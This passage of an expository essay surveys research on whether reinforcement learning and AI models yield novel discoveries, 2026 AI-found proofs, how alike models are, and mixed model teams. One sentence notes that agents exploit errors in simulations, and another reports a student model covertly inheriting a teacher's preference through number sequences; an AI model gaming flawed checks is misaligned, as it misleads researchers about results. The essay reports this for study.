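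AlphaGo Zero ended up far from human play, but it never had to make a large jump from its training distribution because each version of the network trained on games by recent versions. A system that trains on its own verified successes shifts its distribution a little at a time. Solutions it once produced rarely become common, and it can then occasionally find solutions that were previously out of reach.

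Go and chess suit this method unusually well because their rules are complete and every game ends with a definite result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to language models, and researchers disagree about how much it can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argued that the training mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already had. Yue and colleagues tested models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did clearly better with one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them.

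A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 2 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning. After training, it solves 80 of them every time, but it stops exploring and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80 problems and the original solves 2 on average. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 80, but the original solves about 99. If this is what happens in general, reinforcement learning reduces the number of attempts needed to find most solutions but loses some variety, and a developer looking for unlikely solutions should keep using the original model too.

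Some of the untrained models' successes may have been lucky guesses, since many math tests grade only the final answer. In a second 2025 paper, Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models stayed ahead. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. Their small model learned to solve some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the original was weakest.

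The clearest experiment on this point is probably in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It learned to do this with new pairs, and even with longer chains. Training it to imitate correct examples did not have this effect. So reinforcement learning can add a general skill of combining operations that the model had already learned.

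These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Short training on problems that a model can sometimes solve mainly makes it solve them more often. Longer training on tasks that build on one another can produce solutions that were once out of practical reach, much as self-play did. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, so developers include easier versions of the problem or reward partial progress.

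### The mathematics of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compared this favourably with the previous three decades of progress in theoretical computer science. He also noted that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. The failures are hard to interpret because some problems may have needed only more attempts, while others may have needed ideas that the model had no way to reach.

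One result from the release contradicted expert opinion. The fastest known method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers took on the order of $n \log n$ steps, and OpenAI's algorithm takes slightly fewer. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, recalls that people widely believed the old method was the best possible. Harvey adds that most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true".

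The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, later that month, is an even better test of the argument from powered flight. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Trying every possibility takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. Better algorithms might make $c$ smaller, but could never get rid of it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers had built many other results on this assumption. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

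$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no fixed $c$ can work.

*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on October 16 an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The model produced 14 million tokens of output and had no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Fourteen million tokens would be enough for 140 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, far fewer than ten billion. The model could therefore find a refutation with relatively little search, whatever probability it would have given the hypothesis if asked.

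The method seems to have used mostly existing ideas. Anthropic's 92 references range from work on counting solutions to papers on octonions, an exotic number system, though the list doesn't show how much the algorithm draws on each. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Because experts restated the proof in elementary terms so quickly, the obstacle was probably finding the right combination of steps rather than a missing concept, which makes the proof a long shot in the terms used here.

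Humans supplied the problem, its exact statement and the published mathematics, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so on any real computer it is no faster than brute force. Nobody could have discovered its speed advantage by timing programs, and only a proof could establish it. Szeider also confirmed that the formal statement means what OpenAI intended, with a slightly weaker bound, which Lean can't check.

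The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, gives precise limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. It is a different case because most mathematicians had long believed it, but a proof was unlikely. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao's view from March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

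The proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20 looks more like a new connection. It descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov built a function with a zero repeated many times at each point of interest, and used this to limit the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had worked out a simplified setting and guided the search to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a very long chain of theta lifts, a tool from a distant part of number theory.

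Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the proof of the generalised hypothesis on November 16. The proof therefore drew on two companies' models and on a mathematician who had prepared for this problem since student days. This supports the case for diversity, though Claude might have found OpenAI's result by itself. However, each company's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis without the other's help, which supports the case against.

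The verifier mattered even more in this case than in the refutation, because Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, which no human referee could have read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files and found no errors, and a second, independently written checker gave the same result. Rubinstein's 265-page human-readable guide still leaves thirteen steps without a proof in ordinary mathematical language. When OpenAI's October results appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. A model with a checker can therefore search in directions that no colleague can follow.

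There is expert testimony that some of this required new concepts, at least in a modest sense. Scientific American quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who thought a problem about the distribution of primes needed a "new real idea" and that an earlier result by Claude seemed to provide one. Williams thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

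Fortnow expects P versus NP to remain unsolved for now. The problem is, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), from early November, Fortnow still thought it needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own. A month later, after the Riemann proof, Fortnow told readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect a solution soon. Fortnow could be right, but also admits to not having imagined in 2022 that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

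These results refute the strong claim that a model cannot go against the consensus of its training data. They provide much less evidence about gaps in that data. A mathematician needs no new measurements, since every proof follows from axioms that a model already has, and even new concepts are defined using older ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* makes an argument about laboratories and exempts mathematics, where a checker can return a verdict within seconds.

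### Where checking is slow

In the search for better battery materials, a standard computer calculation takes hours and indicates only indirectly whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and researchers then have to interpret the result. At one month per test, 10,000 tests would take one laboratory more than 800 years, or a hundred laboratories about eight years.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes how costs can rise even as ideas become nearly free. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, and one estimate puts it at $2.6 billion. Clinical trials also depend on a limited number of volunteers. An AI that proposes a promising molecule has therefore completed the first step of a process that may take a decade. According to the paper, fields where results can be checked by computer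 should advance faster than the rest.

Simulation can narrow the search before laboratory testing. Suppose a simulation passes 90 per cent of the materials that would work and 1 per cent of those that wouldn't. If one of 10,000 candidates would work, about a hundred will pass, with a 90 per cent chance that the good one is among them. A hundred laboratories could test those in a month.

But simulations are built on current theory, and agents are good at finding designs that exploit errors in them. A simulation can also reject the discoveries that would overturn the theory. One that allowed only periodic crystals would have rejected every quasicrystal, however many candidates a model proposed. A discovery like Shechtman's is missing from both the training data and the theory behind the cheap simulation, so somebody has to pay for the experiment.

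Evans's complaint about missing senses applies here because a new instrument would help the ecologist more than another model trained on the same papers. Once she has radar records, she could give them to her existing model as text or tables, or train a separate model on the raw signals. The separate model is worth having if the signals contain patterns that the text or tables leave out.

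## How alike today's models are, and what would make them differ

An ecologist considering a second company's model needs to know how often it makes the same mistakes as the one she already uses, because ten models whose errors are strongly correlated can be less informative than two whose errors are independent. Researchers have compared hundreds of models, but they have measured several kinds of similarity, and some of the measures make models look more alike than they are.

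### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. On Helm, where questions have three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

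More accurate models agreed more often on their shared errors. According to the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy would agree on about 60 per cent of these errors, and two models one standard deviation above average on about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, compared with 5 for accuracy.

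Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. Exam questions often have one wrong option that looks right, and many human students choose it too. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so two models that both give the true answer can be counted as sharing an error. The more accurate the models, the larger the share of their remaining "errors" that comes from faulty keys. Some of the agreement among accurate models may therefore come from both being right.

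The measure also differs from the error correlation in the averaging formula, since it leaves out how often two models fail together. A hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. Twenty models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted a job, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, which is what five or six random rankings would produce. Some firms will have drawn the same model, and some of the rejected applicants presumably fitted the job badly, so the models are less redundant than that figure suggests.

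*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu et al., 2025) tested models on tasks closer to research. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke projects they cared about into recurring tasks and assembled 1,125 questions. The best models from four companies (GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across tasks was above 0.8. The scores of a single model could differ widely between tasks. GPT-5 scored 85 per cent on planning how to synthesise a molecule but 23 per cent on working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum.

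Some tasks are harder than others, so good human chemists would probably show a positive correlation too. Stronger evidence that the models are alike comes from 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of these questions, although they did fairly well on the rest. A majority vote among the four companies' models would confirm such errors. Song and colleagues also found a few tasks on which the models' scores differed drastically, such as predicting a crystal's lattice from X-ray diffraction. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail on different questions.

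### Similar answers to open questions

Most requests that matter for discovery have no answer key. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers and studied the responses of more than 70 models. To compare two responses, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If the lists for two texts are $a$ and $b$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

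$$\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

For 79 per cent of the requests, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Different models also gave similar responses. When 25 models each answered a request 50 times, the 50 most similar responses came from about eight different models on average. Most of the models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor involving time.

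The high similarity scores are weaker evidence of shared ideas than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these have a similarity of only about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will be far more similar than that even if their ideas differ, as when one short sentence calls time a river and another calls it a thief.

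To find a fairer baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues paired those of the original responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains.

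They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had another model record what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80 per cent of them. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Showing that the models are narrow would require knowing how often people would choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot study, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" responses.

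*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people in 13 languages. Two answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.857 when they came from one model and 0.657 when they came from two different people. The gap appeared in every language, and also when similarity was measured by shared strings of characters instead of embeddings. This is the right comparison for a user who would replace a group of people with many runs of one model. However, one person asked the same question fifty times would also give repetitive answers, and the comparison does not measure how much a second model would add.

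Models from different developers seem to be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of texts. Two models from 2024 had an agreement score of 0.056, slightly above the level for two human readers. Two models from 2026 scored 0.178, more than four times the human level. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but only to about the level between two readers. The newer models therefore have something in common besides a better grasp of what people notice.

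*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined 703 pairs of models and found that the distance in meaning between two models' open-ended answers explains part of the variation in how many errors they share. A developer could use this distance to shortlist models for a team before testing them on questions with known answers.

### Hypotheses from models and from scientists

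*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* applied the same kind of measurement to scientific ideas. Twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI read 50 papers in materials science and 52 in biology, and proposed hypotheses to extend each one. For the materials papers, two hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for two from different companies' models. For biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Asking ten models instead of one increased the number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

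It is tempting to read 2.9 as a count of ideas, but it comes from a formula called the Vendi score. Put the similarities between $n$ answers into a square table, divide every entry by $n$, and find the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The effective number is then

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Ten identical answers score 1, and ten answers with no similarity score 10. If every pair has similarity $s$, one eigenvalue is $(1+9s)/10$ and the other nine are $(1-s)/10$. Similarities of 0.72 and 0.64 then give scores of 3.1 and 3.8, which are close to the published figures for materials science.

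In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, answers expressing different ideas had similarities of 0.70 to 0.72. Ten answers that far apart would also score only 3.1 to 3.2. The requests in that study were mostly not scientific, so the comparison is rough, but a score of about 3 is compatible with ten different hypotheses about the same paper. The hypothesis experiment does show that switching models made hypotheses only a little less similar than running one model again. Without hypotheses from ten human scientists for comparison, it can't show whether ten models' hypotheses are unusually similar.

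In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract the central puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Then 26 models from eight providers proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. The preprints' authors rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to pursue each one. In total, 6,749 authors took part, and after removing careless responses the researchers had 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

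In the December 2026 version of the paper, hypotheses from the 19 models that answer without reasoning first were closely clustered. The seven reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between these hypotheses and those of the human authors. Because the leading models now reason before answering, this finding weakens the claim that current AI has a narrower range of ideas than scientists do. The finding is compatible with the small gain from switching models, because each model may already cover much of the range that another would.

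All 26 models in the study were much less likely than scientists to predict that an expected effect would be absent, for example that street lighting makes no difference to the number of moths. Scientists made a substantive prediction of this kind in 0.8 per cent of papers, and in 90.6 per cent of those cases no model did. Giving the models more of the paper or letting them search the web didn't close the gap. The scientists may have known preliminary results that the models lacked, but a team of all 26 models would still rarely have tested whether an effect existed at all. In medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with no statement that an effect was absent also rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although this trend isn't proof that AI was the cause.

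The models also judged hypotheses in similar ways. They rated almost everything as fairly good, and their scores correlated only weakly with the experts', at no more than 0.35 for any quality. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.3 on a nine-point scale and the authors' own hypotheses 6.2, a preference that the expert ratings don't support. If a mixed team used such a model to select hypotheses, it could lose the variety its members produce. Bao and colleagues did better by training a small model on the experts' ratings. In biology, it picked the hypothesis the expert found more novel in 69 per cent of pairs.

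The people who choose which hypotheses to pursue also narrow the range. The scientists in the survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and a hypothesis's probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty in their decisions. Senior scientists were less willing than others to pursue any of the hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower.

### Where models differ

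Models differ more clearly in style than in substance. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured 67 features of their language and found that models from the same family write alike, while Google's Gemma models differ markedly from the rest. Such stylistic differences can hide similar content. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) had six models write mathematics problems and feedback on essays. Their feedback was 27 to 50 per cent more similar than teachers' feedback by embedding similarity, and 48 to 59 per cent more similar once the researchers masked superficial details. About 81 per cent of the models' mathematics problems required students to compute something, compared with 49 per cent of human-written ones.

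Embedding similarity can therefore be too high when two different ideas share a topic, and too low when the same idea comes with different details. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that it also depends on the length of the texts. A better test would be to ask whether two hypotheses would lead a laboratory to run different experiments, but this needs expert readers.

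Models also differ in which scientific fields they produce the most ideas in. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, gave 19 models 155 open scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model kept adding ideas until it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Reasoning raised Claude's average from about 19 ideas per question to 32–36. These figures show how many ideas each model had, not whether the ideas differed between models, so two models with different totals may still have had the same first ten.

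In *AlienBench* (2026), Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen asked ten models to describe creatures from other planets. Three other models judged how many of ten features, such as the way the creature moves, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. Rolling counted as different, but walking on six legs did not, because it is still walking. Average scores ranged from 3.3 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.6 for Ministral 3 14B, a small open model. On the simplest prompt, every model scored higher than the average of 100 human participants. Longer descriptions tend to score higher because they mention more features, and a model could score well by describing the same rolling creature every time. But the range shows that models differ in how far they depart from familiar examples, and that the most capable model is not necessarily the most inventive.

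### How models become alike

Models start to become alike in pretraining, because developers collect much of their text from the same public web. Where that text mostly supports one answer, separately trained networks will learn to give it a high probability, even if it is wrong. Song and colleagues think that similar data and objectives explain the shared failures better than architectural details do. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of errors. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text and compare their mistakes.

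A gap in pretraining data can also carry over to every model. Bao and colleagues suspect that models rarely predict null results because journals rarely publish them. As evidence, they found that base models, which have had no post-training, did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than instruction-tuned ones.

Preference training then concentrates probability on the answers people like. In its standard mathematical form, the ideal result of this training is

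$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the rating of answer $y$, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model has to stay to its old probabilities. Suppose two models start with different views about the ecologist's missing insects, and raters slightly prefer familiar explanations. With $\beta = 0.2$, training has this effect:

| Explanation | Rating | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
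|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 1.0 | 60% | 83% | 40% | 75% |
| Warming climate | 0.8 | 30% | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| Changed migration | 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 30% | 5% |

The two models give the same explanation 36 per cent of the time before training and 66 per cent afterwards, although neither has seen the other's answers. Model B now rarely gives the unusual explanation that made it worth consulting. The raters' preference for familiar explanations caused this change, since the probabilities would have stayed the same if the raters had scored all three explanations equally.

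*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues in which preference training reduced the variety of a model's outputs. The paper argues that raters' preferences are the wrong objective for generating hypotheses, because the raters' views come from the same consensus as the training data. Its experiment with twelve models can't separate the effect of preference training from that of shared pretraining, because it didn't compare the models before and after post-training.

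Another source of similarity is distillation, the common practice of training a smaller model on text from a larger one. The student can acquire the teacher's habits along with its skills. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model with a systematic preference generated only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers picked up the preference. The effect disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models, so this hidden transfer mainly makes models that share a base more alike. Ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates visible answers, can also make models with different bases more alike.

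AI-written text on the web spreads models' habits more widely, because it enters the pretraining data of every company that collects it. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, rare material disappears first and variety shrinks. Their experiments largely replaced human text with generated text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse in this way when developers kept the original data and added the generated text to it, which is closer to what happens on the web.

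Benchmarks influence which of these changes developers keep. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found in *NOVELTYBENCH* that, of 67 papers introducing benchmarks, over 90 per cent score a model on one answer per question. If a new training method slightly improves a model's usual answer but eliminates nine good alternatives, its score on such a benchmark rises, and the developer adopts the method. Competitors who rank their models by the same benchmarks have the same reason to adopt it.

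Zhang and colleagues built a test that rewards models for giving different answers. They sampled ten answers from each of 20 models and used a classifier to group answers together when a person who had seen one would gain little from seeing another. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. Within a family, the smallest models were the most varied. The Llama model with 1 billion weights gave 6.7 distinct answers, and the one with 405 billion gave 3.2. Some of the small models' variety came from poor answers, and when quality was taken into account, the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one. The smallest Gemma model, however, still did better than the largest.

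### Making them differ

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery and one that told it to avoid whatever most models would choose. With these two prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. Measures of how much the texts varied improved much more, so a good part of the gain may have been in wording rather than ideas.

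More detailed prompts can make outputs differ more. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had models write opening chapters of novels. With basic prompts, newer and more capable models produced chapters that were little more varied than those of older models. Giving each simulated writer an individual biography lowered the similarity between chapters aimed at prize-nominated fiction from 0.68 to 0.58. The ecologist could likewise write a different career history for each instance.

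Developers can also reward diversity during training. In DARLING, a method introduced in 2025 by researchers at Meta and other institutions, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a classifier identifies which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by a measure of how much it differs from the others, so a strange but useless answer gets almost no reward, and neither does a good answer that repeats the rest. The researchers reported that this produced better and more novel answers than training for quality alone. In competition mathematics, the model succeeded more often both on the first attempt and over many attempts. These results lend some support to the case for one strong model, since the variety comes from a single set of weights. The method's main weakness is that the model can learn only the differences that the classifier detects.

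Another approach uses the differences that already exist. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, took 18 open models and trained a router, a small program that reads a question and predicts which model will give the best set of 50 answers. They scored each set by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total:

| Way of choosing a model | Score |
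|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 18.1% |
| The best single model for all questions | 23.8% |
| The trained router | 26.3% |
| A perfect router | 33.0% |

The gap between the best single model and the perfect router shows that the best model varies from question to question. The trained router closed about a quarter of that gap. On a separate set of questions, its advantage over the best single model was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also found no dominant model among frontier versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

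None of these methods gives a model new information about the world. Singer and Garzino Demo propose training models on different data and with different architectures, but this proposal has the least direct evidence. The "base architectures" in Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression are mostly families of transformers, so the finding that accurate models share errors across architectures is weak evidence about networks with a fundamentally different design. The best evidence for different data is still indirect. For example, Koepke and colleagues measured greater disagreement between vision models and language models.

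*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes collecting such data by requiring AI systems to register every hypothesis in a public repository before testing it. The repository would also record failures. Developers could then train new models on failed experiments that no journal published, and reward those models for hypotheses unlike those already registered. If the reward ignored quality, it would favor false hypotheses, because they are the easiest unregistered ones to find.

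Developers also need a reason to pay for models that differ, and competition may give them one. In 2024, Manish Raghavan analysed a game in which players do best if they are both right and different from the others. According to a summary by Kim, Garg and colleagues, a player may do better by raising its model's temperature, or by using a different model from its competitors, than by using the most accurate model.

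This is the same incentive that divides Kitcher's scientists between two methods, and it supports Sutskever's guess that competing agents would seek out approaches nobody has taken. The incentive works only if the reward depends on what others have already found. A drug company, for example, gains little from finding a molecule that a rival has already patented, but a leaderboard that scores each model separately doesn't reward models for being different.

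## Whether mixed teams of models discover more than the best single model

A laboratory that can pay for three answers to a hard question could ask three different models or ask its best model three times. The first well-known experiments on this choice gave opposite results. In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Agents, in which several different models each write an answer and another model, the aggregator, combines the answers into one. They reported that the combined answer was better than any single model's answer. In 2025, Li and colleagues used the same arrangement but took all the answers from one strong model. They reported that this version, Self-MoA, did better than the mixture of different models.

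### The selection bottleneck

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) argue in *When Agents Disagree* that a mixed team usually produces a wider range of answers than the best model, but its answers are worse on average. Whether the team is worth having then depends on how well the selector picks out the good answers.

Let $B$ be the average quality of the best model's answers, $M$ the average quality of the mixed team's answers, and $O$ the average quality of the team's best answer to each question. A selector has quality $s = 0$ if it picks at random and $s = 1$ if it always picks the best answer. The expected quality of its choice is

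$$(1-s)M + sO$$

and this is higher than $B$ only if

$$s > s^* = \frac{B-M}{O-M}$$

Suppose the ecologist scores explanations out of 100. Her best model averages 70, three different models average 64, and the best of their three explanations averages 76. The threshold is (70 − 64)/(76 − 64), or 0.5. With a selector of quality 0.8, the mixed team scores 73.6. With a selector of quality 0.3, it scores 67.6, so she would have done better to ask only the best model.

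The formula assumes that repeated runs of one model are equally good, which is often false. If the best of three runs of the ecologist's strongest model averages 74, the same-model team scores $70 + 4s$ and the mixed team $64 + 12s$, so the threshold above which the mixed team wins rises to 0.75.

Maryanskyy and colleagues gave teams of three agents 42 tasks, including debugging, probability puzzles, short fiction and policy questions. Three other models judged each team's final answer against a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 50 per cent means the team did no better than one run of Opus.

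| Team | Method of combining | Win rate | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges pick one | 93% | 73% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Judges pick one | 81% | 61% |
| Three instances of Opus | Judges pick one | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Agents vote | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet blends all three | 18% | 31% |

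The last column shows results from judges that took no part in picking the winning answers. The original judges had also picked those answers, so they were partly rating their own choices. With the new judges, the team that included GPT-5.4 led a single run of Opus by 11 points, down from 31.

Even the smaller lead may not come from diversity. Both winning teams included Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these judges tend to rate Gemini's answers above Opus's, a team could win by picking Gemini's answer every time, and three instances of Gemini might do as well. Maryanskyy and colleagues leave a comparison with the strongest model in the pool to future work. Another reason for some doubt is that DeepSeek, the only original judge whose developer had no model in any team, gave the three instances of Opus a slightly higher win rate (62 per cent) than the team with GPT-5.4 (60 per cent).

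The independent judges declared a tie in every comparison involving the three instances of Opus, which Maryanskyy and colleagues take as evidence that the answers were interchangeable. But these judges often declared ties between other answers too. One did so in 99.6 per cent of all its comparisons, and the other two in 77 and 50 per cent.

Blending may have done poorly because Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote the blended answers. The experiment therefore partly compares Sonnet's writing with Opus's. The strangest result was that replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Haiku improved the team, but this was not one of the planned comparisons.

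The experiment doesn't settle the dispute between Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA. Both earlier studies blended their answers, so the difference between blending and selecting can't by itself explain why they disagree. Maryanskyy and colleagues hypothesize that Mixture-of-Agents refined its answers over several rounds and that this worked like a better selector.

When a proof checker selects the answer, $s$ is close to 1 and a low average hardly matters, so the laboratory only needs to compare the mixed team's best answer with the best from an equal number of runs of its strongest model. When a model selects hypotheses by rating their plausibility, the harm from a low average can outweigh the benefit of extra variety.

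### Exam questions and forecasts

Many questions have a fixed set of possible answers, and a team can simply vote. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that the accuracy of identical agents rose at first as they added more, then levelled off. Their explanation uses the number of "effective channels", or lines of reasoning that don't duplicate one another. If each new channel has a probability $\alpha$ of supplying evidence that the team was missing, the share of the original uncertainty that remains after $K$ channels is at most

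$$(1-\alpha)^K$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, two agents that reason independently leave at most 49 per cent of the uncertainty. Sixteen agents could leave 59 per cent if they reason so similarly that they amount to one and a half independent channels. Yang and colleagues report a similar result on seven benchmarks, where two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

These experiments used small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and one of the main comparisons is between a mixture of three models and their average rather than the best of them. The theory also assumes that every new channel is equally likely to supply what is missing, so it leaves out evidence that all the models lack.

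Yang and colleagues count different prompts as diversity too, and some of their gains came from prompts alone. With the same pool of models throughout, eight agents voting on a set of school mathematics problems answered 90.5 per cent correctly when they all had the same role and 93.7 per cent when their roles differed. When the agents debated instead, the figures were 75.4 and 85.7 per cent.

*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) gives an idea of how much a team gains from its members' accuracy and how much from their differences. It tested teams of three, drawn from 11 open models of similar size, on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Random teams averaged about 71.9 per cent accuracy. Choosing the three most accurate models raised this by about 2.8 points to 74.7 per cent, and also considering how much the models' errors differed added another 0.8 points, for 75.5 per cent.

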